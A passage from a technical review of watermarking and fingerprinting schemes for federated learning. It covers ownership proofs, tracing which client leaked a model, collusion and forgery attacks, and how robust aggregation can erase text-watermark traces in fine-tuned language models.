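The evidence for each participant is also weak. Each participant got five generated triggers, and with ten classes an unrelated model would classify all five as intended about once in 100,000 tries. Meeting Tekgul and colleagues' threshold would take at least 20 triggers per participant, which would probably reduce the number of participants the model can accommodate.

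Li, Wang and Liew put the extra time for one mark at no more than 1.4% of a training epoch. But the aggregator has to mark a separate copy for every participant in every round. Marking 200 copies with one set of generated triggers each would take about 50 seconds, compared with 44 to 200 seconds for an epoch.

### Keys made up afterwards

The dated root also stops a rival from making up a key to fit the finished model. Such a key is as easy to make for weight watermarks as for trigger sets. *FedSOV* gives an example in which a forger wants to extract a 1 from the weights $(0.1048, 0.1316, 0.1148, -0.1190)$. The forger picks three entries of the key row freely, say $-0.5$, $-0.5$ and $-4$, and solves for the remaining one, about $6.16$, so that the products of the weights and key entries add up to almost exactly 1. The forger repeats this for every bit without changing the weights.

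It is even easier for the forger to draw a random key, read whatever bits come out of the model, and claim that string as the message. The match is perfect by construction, so it isn't evidence of ownership. *MeMark* (2026), a scheme for spiking neural networks (which compute with brief pulses), reports a similar test on a model's outputs. A forged key initially matched 16 of 32 bits, and choosing inputs to suit the model raised this to all 32.

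An advance commitment like the one Adi and colleagues require rules this out, but it should cover more than the key. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends also committing to the method of reading the mark, the threshold, the way of estimating chance matches and a hash of the reference model. Otherwise, a claimant could later lower the threshold until the suspect model passed.

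Early registration doesn't stop every false claim, because someone could register a huge number of keys and wait for one to match. With 32-bit marks and a billion registered keys, the chance that at least one key matches a given unrelated model is about 21%. With 40-bit marks, it is about 0.1%.

A dishonest accuser can also prepare a key that fits nearly every model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* with adversarial images, which often fool more than one network. The accuser makes the images with its own model, registers them as a trigger set with a genuine date, and later accuses somebody who trained a model independently. In realistic configurations, the false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested, on models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on Amazon's commercial Rekognition service.

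A dishonest client in FedIPR could do the same, since the triggers there are adversarial images too.

Weight marks have a similar loophole. The scale factors in normalisation layers usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive. A client could register a key with only positive entries and a message of all ones, and the mark would appear in almost any network. A judge therefore has to control both how and when claimants generate their keys.

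### Proving a claim without revealing a secret

FedSOV prevents a claimant from choosing either the matrix or the message. The matrix for reading the bits is public and the same for everyone. The message is a hash of all the clients' concatenated public keys. Every client embeds the same message in the scale factors using FedIPR's penalty, so the message's length doesn't depend on the number of clients. Each client keeps its private signing key.

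Verification has two steps. The verifier reads the bits from the suspect model and compares them with the hash of the list of public keys. Then it sends the client a random message to sign, and checks the signature against the client's entry in the list. The private key never leaves the client, and a recording of one proof can't be reused for another because the random message changes each time.

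A forger would need a list that includes its own public key and has a hash close to the bits in the model. The match need not be exact because training and removal attacks flip some bits, so the verifier has to tolerate errors. If it tolerates 365 errors in 2,048 bits, a forger may first flip 365 bits in its own favour, and then needs a hash within about 730 bits of the original. A random hash differs from the original in about 1,024 bits, give or take 23, so the chance of one being that close is below $2^{-128}$. FedSOV derives its minimum match rate of about 82% this way.

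Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *FedZKP*, keep this design but replace the signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the client knows a secret without revealing anything else about it. Each client makes a puzzle from a random table $A$ of zeros and ones and a secret string $s$:

$$y = A s \oplus e$$

Here $\oplus$ means addition in which $1 + 1 = 0$, and $e$ flips a fixed number of the bits, a quarter of them in the experiments. The client publishes $A$ and $y$. Anyone could find $s$ by ordinary algebra if no bits were flipped, but cryptographers believe the flips make the problem exponentially hard.

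To prove that it knows the solution, the client draws two random strings $v$ and $f$ and a random shuffle $\pi$, and puts three things into sealed digital envelopes:

- the shuffle $\pi$ and the string $Av \oplus f$
- the shuffled string $\pi(f)$
- the shuffled string $\pi(f \oplus e)$

The verifier chooses two envelopes at random, and the client opens them. The top two give $Av$, and the verifier checks that the table $A$ can produce it. The top and bottom, together with $y$, give $A(v \oplus s)$, and the verifier makes the same check. The bottom two give $\pi(e)$, which must contain the right number of ones. Any two envelopes look random, because $v$ hides the secret and the shuffle hides which bits the client flipped.

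Somebody who doesn't know the solution can prepare envelopes that pass for two of the three choices, so they pass a round with probability 2/3. The probability of passing all 300 rounds is about $10^{-53}$. In the experiments, 300 rounds took the client 2.2 seconds and the verifier 17.9 seconds. FedSOV's signature is much faster, taking about 11 milliseconds to create and 40 to check.

A verifier can show a signature to other people, who can check it themselves, but a record of the zero-knowledge exchange won't convince them, because anyone who knew the verifier's choices in advance could have faked it. That protects the client's privacy, but a court may prefer the signature.

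Every FedZKP proof requires the puzzles of all clients because the verifier has to recompute their hash. With ten clients, the exchange takes 824 kilobytes. Each puzzle adds about 70 kilobytes, so 10,000 clients would need about 700 megabytes. If the message were the root of a Merkle tree instead of this hash, a client among those 10,000 would need only its own puzzle and 14 short strings.

Both schemes assume that the clients are honest and the server follows the protocol. In FedZKP, the clients can partly check the server. Each client looks for its own puzzle in the list and counts the entries. If there are as many entries as clients and every client finds its own, the server can't have added itself to the list unless it invented some of the clients.

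These schemes protect the secret behind an ownership claim but leave the mark exposed. The bits, the matrix and their place in the network are public, so a thief can learn what to erase without waiting for an ownership proof. Both papers tested removal by adding random noise to the scale factors. In the tests by Yang, Gu and colleagues, pushing a 2,048-bit mark below the safe match rate lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.1% to 78.6%. In FedSOV's tests, the accuracy loss was at least 14 to 23 points.

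That is encouraging, but random noise makes no use of the matrix or the bits. A thief who had both, along with some training data, could run the embedding penalty in reverse, pushing every sum towards the wrong sign while still training on the ordinary task. That would probably reduce accuracy less than noise does. Because all the clients share one mark, a thief who removes it removes every co-owner's evidence.

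### Proving participation without a mark

*FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) lets clients prove ownership without changing the model. After each round, the participating clients jointly sign the new global model. The server combines their partial signatures into one, which shows that enough clients signed but not which ones. It also sends the participants a shared secret number $K$. The service provider, the company that runs the finished model, receives the model, the group's public key $V$ and a check value computed from $K$ and $V$.

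A client that wants to prove its participation first sends the provider a hash of its copy of the model. If the provider's model has the same hash, the client shows the joint signature. Anyone could have copied the signature, so the client must also show that it knows $K$. The provider turns $V$ into a number $g$, picks a random $\rho$ and sends $g^{\rho}$. The client returns $(g^{\rho})^{K}$. The provider removes $\rho$ from the exponent to get $g^{K}$ and compares its hash with the check value. The provider never learns $K$, and every participant would send the same reply.

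The provider therefore can't tell which client is asking, who else took part, or whether the same client asked about another round. FedSOV and FedZKP don't provide this anonymity, because the client points to its own entry in a list. The receipt also doesn't reduce accuracy, has no capacity limit and works under secure aggregation. In tests on MNIST with 10 to 100 clients, a proof took 0.06 seconds. İşler and colleagues report 0.97 seconds of extra time per round for 100 clients, but in their detailed timings that is the time for secure aggregation itself. Signing and combining the signatures took about 0.4 seconds.

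However, the two hashes agree only if the models are identical, so a thief can defeat the proof by changing the last decimal of a single weight. FedPoP works if the provider runs the unaltered model and answers honestly. A receipt also covers only one round, so a client that left early holds proof for a model that may no longer be in use.

All participants in a round hold the same $K$, so any of them could give it and the signature to an outsider, who could then prove participation. The server, which generates $K$, could do the same.

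Even a sound proof of participation shows only that the prover holds a secret issued to the participants. It doesn't show how much data the client contributed, or whether it trained at all, since a free-rider gets the same receipt. It also doesn't settle who owns the model. İşler and colleagues treat participation as the main basis for an ownership claim, and FedSOV gives the server no ownership because it contributes no private data, but both positions are assumptions about what should count. If a million people's phones train a keyboard model, each person could prove participation and still own none of it under the terms of service, while the company that owns it may never have been a client.

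Ownership depends on what the parties agreed, so the hospitals could put a hash of their contract into the Merkle tree next to their keys. The procedure in *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* treats a dispute as inconclusive if more than one claim passes, and even a single successful claim does not settle legal ownership. In a federated project, several valid claims are normal, and an outside auditor could use the shared root to confirm that they come from registered co-owners rather than competing claimants.

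A participation proof also has uses beyond ownership. Under data protection law, for example, a person may ask a company to remove their contribution from a model, and the company must first establish that the person contributed.

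## Finding out which client leaked the model

A mark in the global model appears in every client's copy. If a stolen model from a ten-hospital project turns up for sale, the mark shows that it came from the project but not which hospital leaked it. To identify the leaker, the server has to put a different mark, called a client fingerprint, in each client's copy and record who received which. FedTracker, by Shao and colleagues, puts both the shared mark and a fingerprint into every copy.

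### A shared mark and a private one

FedTracker's global mark is a trigger set that the server trains into each newly averaged model, as in WAFFLE. The server then makes one copy of the model per client, writes a different 128-bit string into each, and sends the copies out.

As described earlier, the server protects accuracy by freezing the batch normalisation layers and restricting the direction of the trigger training. Freezing the layers also protects the fingerprints, which are embedded in the layers' scale factors.

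The server draws a random key matrix $A_i$ and a string $f_i$ of $+1$s and $-1$s for each client $i$. It uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates, to keep the clients' strings as different from each other as possible. It then embeds each string with a penalty like FedIPR's, which pushes each bit's sum $b_{ij}$ towards the intended sign until it is past zero by a margin $\delta$.

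To trace a leaked copy, the server reads it with every client's key and computes a score for each client:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_j \min(\delta,\ b_{ij} f_{ij})$$

The client with the highest score is the suspect. Counting correct bits would be simpler but would ignore how strongly each bit matches or mismatches. Suppose $\delta = 1$ and the three products $b_{ij} f_{ij}$ are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.1 for client A, and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.9 for client B. Both match two bits out of three, but A scores 1.6 and B scores −0.6.

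Shao and colleagues tested this with 10 to 50 clients, 40% of whom trained in each round, and with fingerprints of 64 to 512 bits. The score identified the right client for every copy, including when the clients' data differed. The accuracy loss of less than one point reported earlier includes the effect of the fingerprints.

Removal attacks by a single client did little. Neither thirty epochs of fine-tuning nor storing the weights as 8-bit integers changed the scores much. Writing a second fingerprint over the first lowered the scores, but the right client still had the highest score for all 50 copies. Pruning the batch normalisation layers ruined the model before it hid the leaker. Neural Cleanse, used against the global mark, left at least 69% of the triggers working and lowered the model's accuracy by 4 to 12 points.

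### Why the server renews the fingerprints

Averaging dilutes a fingerprint, like any change made to only one copy, and every client would receive the same mixture of fingerprints in the next round. The server therefore writes each client's fingerprint into that client's copy again before sending it.

Traces of the fingerprints left in the shared model can build up over successive rounds. Suppose ten clients take part in every round and the server always restores each client's fingerprint to full strength in that client's copy. If nothing else interfered, the shared model would carry 10% of every fingerprint after one round, 19% after two and 88% after twenty, by which point any leaked copy would match every client.

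Shao and colleagues counter this by stopping the insertion early and by using more fingerprint bits in total than there are scale factors. They chose that threshold because FedIPR's theorem no longer guarantees that all the bits fit once they outnumber the scale factors. By Cover's formula, though, random bits almost always fit until their number approaches twice the number of weights.

The paper's own comparison suggests that the margins matter. With ResNet-18 and 30 clients, counting matching bits identified the right client for only 7 of the 30 copies (23.3%). Each of the other 23 copies matched some innocent client's bits at least as well as its holder's, and only the margins, which the score takes into account, distinguished the two clients.

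This complicates the evidence against an accused client. For a model from outside the project, 115 matching bits out of 128 would keep the chance of a false match below $2^{-64}$, even after checking 50 clients. But that calculation assumes an innocent client's bits match only by chance, which is false for a copy from inside the project because averaging has left traces of those bits in it. Shao and colleagues report how often the top score was right, but give no probability that it is wrong. The rule also always selects a client, so it should be applied only after a successful check of the global mark.

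### Tracing a language model by asking it questions

Reading FedTracker's fingerprints requires the suspect model's weights. If the thief runs the model as a web service, the group can show ownership with the trigger set but can't tell who leaked the model.

Clients' marks can collide even when each client has its own triggers. *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023) found that in a test with 100 clients on CIFAR-10, at least 87% had marks that collided with other clients'. Most of the wrong identifications involved two clients with the same target label, which is hard to avoid when 100 clients share ten labels. The scheme by Xu and colleagues keeps a small part of the network out of the averaging and gives every client a different label, so it needs at least as many classes as clients.

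Language models have far more room. They look up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that gives it a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama-2-7B the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. *EmbTracker* uses one row per client as the fingerprint:

1. Each client signs a message with its private key. The server hashes the signature to pick a word from the vocabulary, which becomes that client's trigger word. It also picks a universal trigger word for its own use.
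2. The server inserts the universal word into some of its own training sentences and pairs them with an unusual output, such as an invitation to click a link. It trains only that word's row and freezes everything else. This happens once.
3. Before sending a copy to a client, the server puts the trained row in the place of that client's trigger word and restores the universal word's original row. In this copy, only the client's own word sets off the unusual output.
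4. The clients train with a method such as LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the rest alone. They send back only the new weights. The server averages these and trains them briefly on its trigger sentences to strengthen the mark.

The rows never return to the server, so averaging can't blend them. Each additional client costs a table edit instead of a training run.

To trace a leak, the server queries the suspect model with sentences that contain each client's word. It accuses a client if that client's word works at least 90% of the time and nobody else's does. In tests with ten clients on eleven datasets, the right word worked 95% to 100% of the time. Other clients' words worked less than 10% of the time in the two question-answering tests that tracked them. Accuracy mostly stayed within two points of the unmarked model's, though it fell by 3.4 points on one dataset of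 questions about images.

Fine-tuning on other data left the trigger's success rate close to or above 90% in almost all cases. When a client wrote a second trigger into its copy, the original still worked 98.4% of the time. The proposed remedy for rival triggers is to register them with a trusted authority and accept the one with the earliest date.

These attackers didn't know where to look, but finding the row may be easy. Federated training never changes the embedding table, so a client that started from a public model like Llama-2 could compare its table with the published one. The only row that differed would be its fingerprint, and copying the original row back would remove it without loss of accuracy. The paper assumes that clients don't know about the watermarking, and its experiments don't include this comparison. A server could prevent the comparison by starting from a private base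 model, but two clients could still find the rows by comparing their copies with each other.

Hashing each signature to a single word also limits the number of clients. With 1,000 clients and 32,000 words, about 16 pairs of clients would share a word by chance, so a large project would need several words per client.

### Marks that change over time

In *FedCIP* (Liang and Wang, 2023), the clients watermark the model and replace the watermark every few rounds. The server sends every client the same model.

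Training runs in cycles of one or more rounds, and the same clients take part throughout a cycle. The server gives each client its own region of the weights, and the client writes a string into the signs of those weights. The next cycle's participants write new strings. The strings in a leaked copy therefore show which cycle it came from, and the server's records list which clients took part in that cycle.

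If five of ten clients take part in each cycle, one leaked copy narrows the suspects to five. If the thief leaks again from another cycle, the server keeps only the suspects who took part in both. For $K$ clients, a fraction $C$ of whom take part in each cycle, Liang and Wang give the expected number of suspects after $n$ leaks as $K C^n$. In the ten-client example, this falls below one at the fourth leak.

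That count is too optimistic. The thief is on every list by definition, so the lists single out the thief only if no innocent client is on all of them too. With nine innocent clients, four of them on each list, at least one innocent client is on every list about 32% of the time after four leaks and 7% after six.

Tracing can also fail between cycles, because the participants in a new cycle receive the last model of the previous one and could leak it before writing their own strings into it. The watermark would then point to the previous cycle's participants, so the server would have to treat both groups as suspects.

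Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, object that the method needs the full weights of several leaked models, while a thief may take one good copy and never return. Liang and Wang acknowledge that tracing depends on repeated theft, but argue that it still raises the thief's risk compared with no tracing. Their experiments measure how well the marks survive, but not how often the lists identify the right client. The marks could be read with 99% accuracy even when they changed every round, and 50 rounds of fine-tuning did not damage them.

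### Clients who pool their copies

Fingerprints make each client's copy of the model different, so dishonest clients can look for them by comparing copies. Two clients who subtracted one FedTracker copy from the other would see which scale factors carry the fingerprints, since everything else is identical. One person could do this alone by registering as two clients.

The simplest attack is for a group of clients to average their copies. Weight fingerprints can survive this if the group is small. Suppose one bit, under A's key, has a product of 1.0 in A's copy and −0.4 in everyone else's. Averaging A's copy with one other gives 0.3, which still gives the correct bit. Averaging it with four others gives −0.12, which doesn't. Shao and colleagues didn't test such groups.

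Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González traced colluding clients in an experiment with 100 clients and a small network on MNIST. They gave each client a direction in weight space perpendicular to all the others. When $c$ clients average their copies, the reading along each one's direction falls from 1 to about $1/\sqrt{c}$, while an innocent client's stays around 0. When six colluders also pruned 80% of the neurons, a threshold of 0.11 still identified all six in each of 500 random groups.

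Trigger-based fingerprints did much worse. They identified every client that leaked an unaltered copy, but missed both members of a colluding pair in 99.4% of trials. The authors suspected that too few neurons stored the trigger answers. Randomly switching off a fifth of the neurons during marking spread the answers across more neurons, and the method then caught at least one colluder in every trial.

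That remedy didn't carry over to larger networks, according to *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's method, the server trains each copy so that its average with another copy still gives one of the two clients' answers. The server also adjusts the trigger images to make this easier.

All clients share the same triggers in this scheme but have different labels for them. For each trigger, the server secretly decides how popular each label will be and draws the clients' labels accordingly. If the suspect model answers with a label of popularity $p$, each client's suspicion score changes by

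$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \ \text{ if the client has that label}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

A match on a label that 1% of clients have adds almost 10 points, and a miss subtracts 0.1. For a label that half of them have, a match adds 1 point and a miss subtracts 1. An innocent client's expected change is always zero, so its score fluctuates around zero, while a guilty client's score rises.

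With 20 clients, this caught at least one member of every colluding pair at the end of training. It also caught every group of five on CIFAR-100 but missed 54% of them on CIFAR-10. It was less reliable for copies from earlier in training. On CIFAR-10, pairs who averaged their copies from round 250 escaped at least 63% of the time, depending on which version of the triggers the server used, and lost only about one point of accuracy.

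The formula limits false accusations only if the triggers are independent of their labels, and adjusting the images weakens that assumption. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore raised the permitted rate of false accusations to 10% to measure the errors. Their method accused an innocent client in at most 4.2% of the collusion tests and accused some client for 8.4% of unrelated models. At the intended limit of one in a million, they saw no false accusations.

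Colluders can also run their copies side by side and refuse any question on which the answers differ. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) counters this by giving the same fingerprints to many copies. Each of the 2,048 copies in its test contained a given fingerprint with probability 0.243. Three colluders would have about 1.4% of the fingerprints in common, or 29 out of 2,048. They wouldn't notice those 29 because their copies would give the same answers, and an innocent holder would almost never have the same 29.

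Other researchers have borrowed codes designed against colluding pirates. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024) describes FedFP, which writes such codes into the batch normalisation layers of federated models. Vulnerability to collusion remains common outside federated learning too. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that colluders can easily merge copies of an image generator into one that doesn't reliably match any of them.

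Xu and colleagues concede that colluding clients could find their reserved part of the network by comparing their copies of the model. They suggest giving clients personalised models, so that the copies also differ in other places.

### A server that frames a client

In FedTracker, the server generates every key and string and makes every copy. Its operator could write client B's fingerprint into a copy, sell it, and accuse B of the leak. An outside judge would see the same evidence as if B had leaked the model. An employee of the operator, or anyone who breaks into the server, could do the same.

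*EmbTracker* ties each trigger word to a client's signature, so the server can't freely choose the word. But the server knows the word and has the trained row, so it can make a copy that points to that client. Registering the triggers doesn't prevent this, since the registration date would be genuine.

Shao and colleagues assume an honest server, as does *EmbTracker*. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues call a fully trusted server a restrictive assumption, because the server might have reasons to collude with dishonest clients. They leave the problem to future work.

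Cryptographers have dealt with a similar problem in the sale of digital goods. In 1996, Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter proposed asymmetric fingerprinting, in which the seller never sees the buyer's marked copy. If the seller can later produce the buyer's secret, it must have found a copy that the buyer leaked.

A federated version could use homomorphic encryption. The client commits to secret bits and sends them encrypted, the server adds the encrypted fingerprint to weights it already knows, and only the client can decrypt the result. But clients ordinarily send back their whole model after training, and the server could read the secret from it. To prevent this, the client would have to return only the difference between the model it received and the model it trained, in which the fingerprint cancels out. BlackCATT already averages such differences, though it does so to keep the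 clients' fingerprints from mixing.

### Tracing when the server sees only sums

Secure aggregation hides what each client sends, but the server still decides what to send them. FedTracker needs only the average of the clients' models, so it can work with secure aggregation. Liang and Wang list it as incompatible because they apply a stricter requirement that the server not modify the model at all. FedTracker's trigger training fails under homomorphic encryption, because the server can't read even the average. The scheme by Xu and colleagues fails even under secure aggregation, because the server needs each client's separate update to the reserved part.

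Sending clients different copies, however, makes their privacy harder to protect. Dario Pasquini and colleagues showed in 2022 that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending manipulated models to all clients but one, so that the others contribute almost nothing to the sum. Clients can protect themselves by checking that they all received the same model, but fingerprinted copies would always fail that check.

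Data owners face a related tracing problem. Suppose a publisher lets hospitals read its documents but not train on them, and marks the text so that a model trained on it picks up a detectable habit. The global model may show the habit, but secure aggregation hides which client caused it. Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026), in *FedAttr*, estimate each client's update from sums over groups of clients. The server requests several sums over random groups that include client $i$ and several over groups that don't, and subtracts the averages:

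$$\hat\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(U_m) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(V_m)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of a group's updates, the groups $U_m$ contain client $i$, and the groups $V_m$ don't. The other clients' updates cancel on average but leave some noise.

The publisher then tests the global model with and without the estimated update and takes the difference in scores. The subtraction matters because the global model already has the habit from earlier rounds. Testing the clients' true updates without it wrongly flagged at least 57% of the innocent clients. Finally, the publisher adds up the differences over all rounds and divides by the square root of the number of rounds.

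When ten clients fine-tuned a small Llama model for five rounds, three of them on marked text, FedAttr flagged those three and no others. It did equally well with up to 100 clients and added 6.3% to the training time. Very uneven data made its estimates noisier. In one setting, the share of clients it caught using marked text fell to 67%, and in a more extreme one it flagged 11% of the clients that hadn't used any. FedAttr can't identify which client leaked a model, because all clients receive the same one.

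The privacy protection looks weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They prove that an estimate reveals little about a client's update when the groups are large, assuming that all clients' data come from the same distribution. But the server also sees the separate sums. Suppose three clients have the updates 3, 5 and 6, and the server learns the pairwise sums 8, 9 and 11. It can compute the first client's update as $(8 + 9 - 11)/2 = 3$. In the main experiment, the server requests 100 sums per round over ten unknown updates, which is almost certainly enough to solve for every update exactly. The paper assumes a server that may be curious but follows the protocol, and such a server could do this calculation without breaking the protocol.

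## A server that filters out marked updates

FedAttr helps a publisher find the client that trained on its text, but only if the server cooperates. When a client marks its training text, the server's operator may want to remove the marks. Suppose a hospital lets a group train a language model on its data for research, and the server's operator later sells the model. The hospital then needs evidence that the model learned from its data. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) tests whether such evidence survives federated training and whether the server can remove it.

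### From marked text to a marked model

The client has a language model write new answers to the client's own prompts, hides a signal in the wording, and then trains on those answers as usual, without adding a loss term or planting triggers.

The main method in the study comes from John Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it scores every token in its vocabulary before each choice. The method combines the last few tokens with a secret key to pick a random-looking part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. Huang and colleagues mostly used a bonus of 3, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by about 20, for example raising a 25% chance to about 87%. The bonus changes little when only one word fits, so the text stays readable.

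Someone with the key can recompute every green list and count the green tokens. If a text has $N$ tokens, $S$ of them green, and the green list covers a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{S - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, an ordinary text of 1,000 tokens has about 250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 14. A text with 300 green tokens has a p-value of about 0.0002.

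A model trained on marked text picks up a slight preference for the same green tokens in the same contexts, which researchers call radioactivity. To test for it, the client runs the suspect model on its own marked text and checks whether each next-token prediction is green. The test scores the predictions because the text itself is full of green tokens whether or not the model trained on it. It also skips repeated contexts, since otherwise a phrase that occurs a hundred times would count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

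In the experiments, 30 clients with equal amounts of similar data fine-tuned Pythia, a family of small open language models. Two clients replaced their text with text marked with the same key. Although these two had only a fifteenth of the weight in the average, the trace was detectable in the 410-million-parameter model trained on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, with a p-value of $5 \times 10^{-24}$. The trace was weaker in smaller models. On C4, a collection of web pages, the 70-million-parameter model had a p-value of 0.17, above the study's threshold of 0.01.

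These figures are for both clients' text pooled. On C4, with the largest model, each client got a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ when testing alone, and the two together got $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

### How a filter finds a small group

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates, to stop a few clients from sabotaging the model. The trimmed mean, one of the simplest rules, drops the highest and lowest values that the clients sent for each weight and averages the rest. Krum picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. Bulyan selects updates in a similar way and then trims them weight by weight.

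These rules have trouble with large models. Suppose an update has a million weights, honest updates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in each weight, and two marked updates are shifted by 1 in every weight. A shift of 1 is unremarkable in any single weight, since about one honest client in six is that far above the average. The trimmed mean therefore keeps the marked clients' values in most weights. But the same two clients are shifted in all million weights, so along the direction that combines these shifts, their updates lie 1,000 standard deviations from the honest ones.

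Krum and similar methods compare whole updates, which helps them detect a large shared shift. But honest updates with a million weights are already far apart, so a smaller shared shift barely changes the distances between updates.

A strong robust aggregator searches for the revealing direction. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes or downweights those that contribute most to the variance, and repeats this until the remaining updates no longer spread unusually far in any direction. If $\mu$ is the average of the honest updates and $\lambda$ is their variance in the direction where they vary most, the result satisfies

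$$\lVert \text{result} - \mu \rVert \le \beta \sqrt{\lambda}$$

For a strong aggregator, $\beta$ is on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of bad clients. For simpler rules it can be as large as order $\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, so with a million weights their guarantee is about a thousand times looser.

Until recently, strong aggregators were impractical for language models. The standard methods need a table with $d^2$ entries for a layer with $d$ weights, or a trillion entries for a million weights, so people split the layers into small pieces and lost much of the protection. RandEigen, published by De Zhang Lee and colleagues in 2025, estimates the important directions from random projections and can usually process a whole layer at once.

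### The defence as a removal attack

Huang and colleagues assumed a server that follows the protocol in every respect except that it uses RandEigen instead of the plain average. The server doesn't have the key. It does know what share of the clients mark their data, which a real server would have to guess. These are the results with two marking clients out of 30:

| Text | Pythia model (parameters) | p-value, averaging | p-value, RandEigen | Loss, averaging | Loss, RandEigen |
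|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 160 million | 0.0013 | 0.55 | 3.1571 | 3.1573 |
| C4 | 410 million | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.61 | 2.8024 | 2.8026 |
| Alpaca | 160 million | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.23 | 1.4818 | 1.4868 |
| Alpaca | 410 million | $5 \times 10^{-24}$ | 0.28 | 1.2917 | 1.2542 |

After filtering, the models looked as if they had never seen the marked text. The largest increase in loss was 0.34%, and in one case the loss fell by 2.9%.

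Having more clients mark their updates didn't help. When nine of 30 clients did so, the p-value for the 160-million-parameter model on C4 was $3 \times 10^{-14}$ under averaging and 0.73 under RandEigen, which removed about 90% of the marked updates.

The reported rates imply that with nine marking clients, the server removed roughly 16 of the 30 updates in a typical layer, and that eight of those came from honest clients. This did little damage because all the clients had similar data, so the remaining updates carried much the same information. Discarding an update would do more damage if it came from the only hospital that treats a certain disease. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers, includes a preliminary test with uneven data, in which RandEigen sometimes rejected every client's update and left nothing to average.

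The 2025 experiments used only one family of models and one strong aggregator, and Huang and colleagues didn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary.

### Why a stronger mark is easier to catch

The filter can detect marked updates partly because the marking clients train on text that a language model wrote, while the others train on the original text. Even when Huang and colleagues set the bonus to zero, so that the generated text carried no mark, only 0.7% of those clients' updates got past the filter.

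To isolate the mark, they then gave every client text from the same language model. The honest clients' text had no bonus, and the marking clients' bonus varied:

| Bonus | Marking clients' updates that passed (%) | p-value, averaging | p-value, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 21.6 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.0 | $1 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.7 | $3 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.79 |

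In the first row there was nothing to find, and RandEigen seems to have removed about 40% of the clients roughly at random. Honest clients made up 93% of those removed and 93% of all clients.

A larger bonus pushes the text further from what the language model would otherwise have written, and the clients' updates shift with it. Because the marking clients share a key, they favour the same tokens in the same contexts, so their updates form a tight group on one side of the honest ones. A strong aggregator is designed to detect this pattern. A very large bonus also makes the text less coherent and harder to learn from, which probably explains why the trace under averaging was weaker at a bonus of 5 than at 3.

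A text watermark at the other extreme leaves the language model's word probabilities unchanged on average and uses the key only to choose among the likely next words. In the 2025 study, updates from one such watermark passed the filter as often as unmarked ones (60.7%), but the trained model had no detectable trace of it, with p-values close to 0.5.

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* complicates the suggestion in the 2025 paper's title that a mark can't both pass into the model and get past the filter. Another mark that mostly preserves the word probabilities gave a p-value of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ for Pythia under averaging. Its updates also passed RandEigen 59% of the time when the honest clients used text from the same language model. The rate fell to 3% only when the honest clients used the original text, and in that case the filter was mostly detecting machine-written text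 rather than the watermark.

### Why FedIPR's marks survived

Li and colleagues had earlier reported that FedIPR's marks stay verifiable under robust aggregation. Ten clients trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, each with its own 80 triggers or 80 weight bits. These are the shares that matched:

| Aggregation rule | Triggers (%) | Weight bits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 98.8 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 79.8 | 100 |
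| Bulyan | 68.7 | 98.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.3 | 97.5 |

The rules weakened the triggers considerably, but about 50 of the 80 still matched under the trimmed mean. With ten classes, an unrelated model would match about eight. The p-value for about 50 matches is $4 \times 10^{-30}$, so the evidence remained strong even after more than a third of the triggers were lost.

Filtering hardly damaged the watermark bits in the weights. FedIPR's penalty stops once the bits are securely in place, so a client that has finished embedding them sends an almost ordinary update. It can repair any damaged bits in a later round when the server accepts its update.

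The aggregation rules were also weaker than RandEigen. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* gives an idea of how much this matters. For Qwen, a language model with 600 million parameters, fine-tuned on Alpaca, the green-list mark had a p-value of $9 \times 10^{-60}$ under averaging. Two older aggregators, which can't achieve their strong theoretical guarantees in models this large, raised the p-value to $5 \times 10^{-27}$ and $6 \times 10^{-43}$, while RandEigen raised it to 0.39.

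But the filter's strength probably doesn't fully explain the failure. In a test with Pythia, the 2026 paper also used Multi-Krum, after mixing each update with its nearest neighbours. Two of 30 clients marked their text, and each client had a different mixture of two datasets. The green-list mark failed in all three versions of this test, with p-values between 0.28 and 0.54. The paper gives no result for plain averaging on the same mixtures, so the uneven data may have contributed to the failure.

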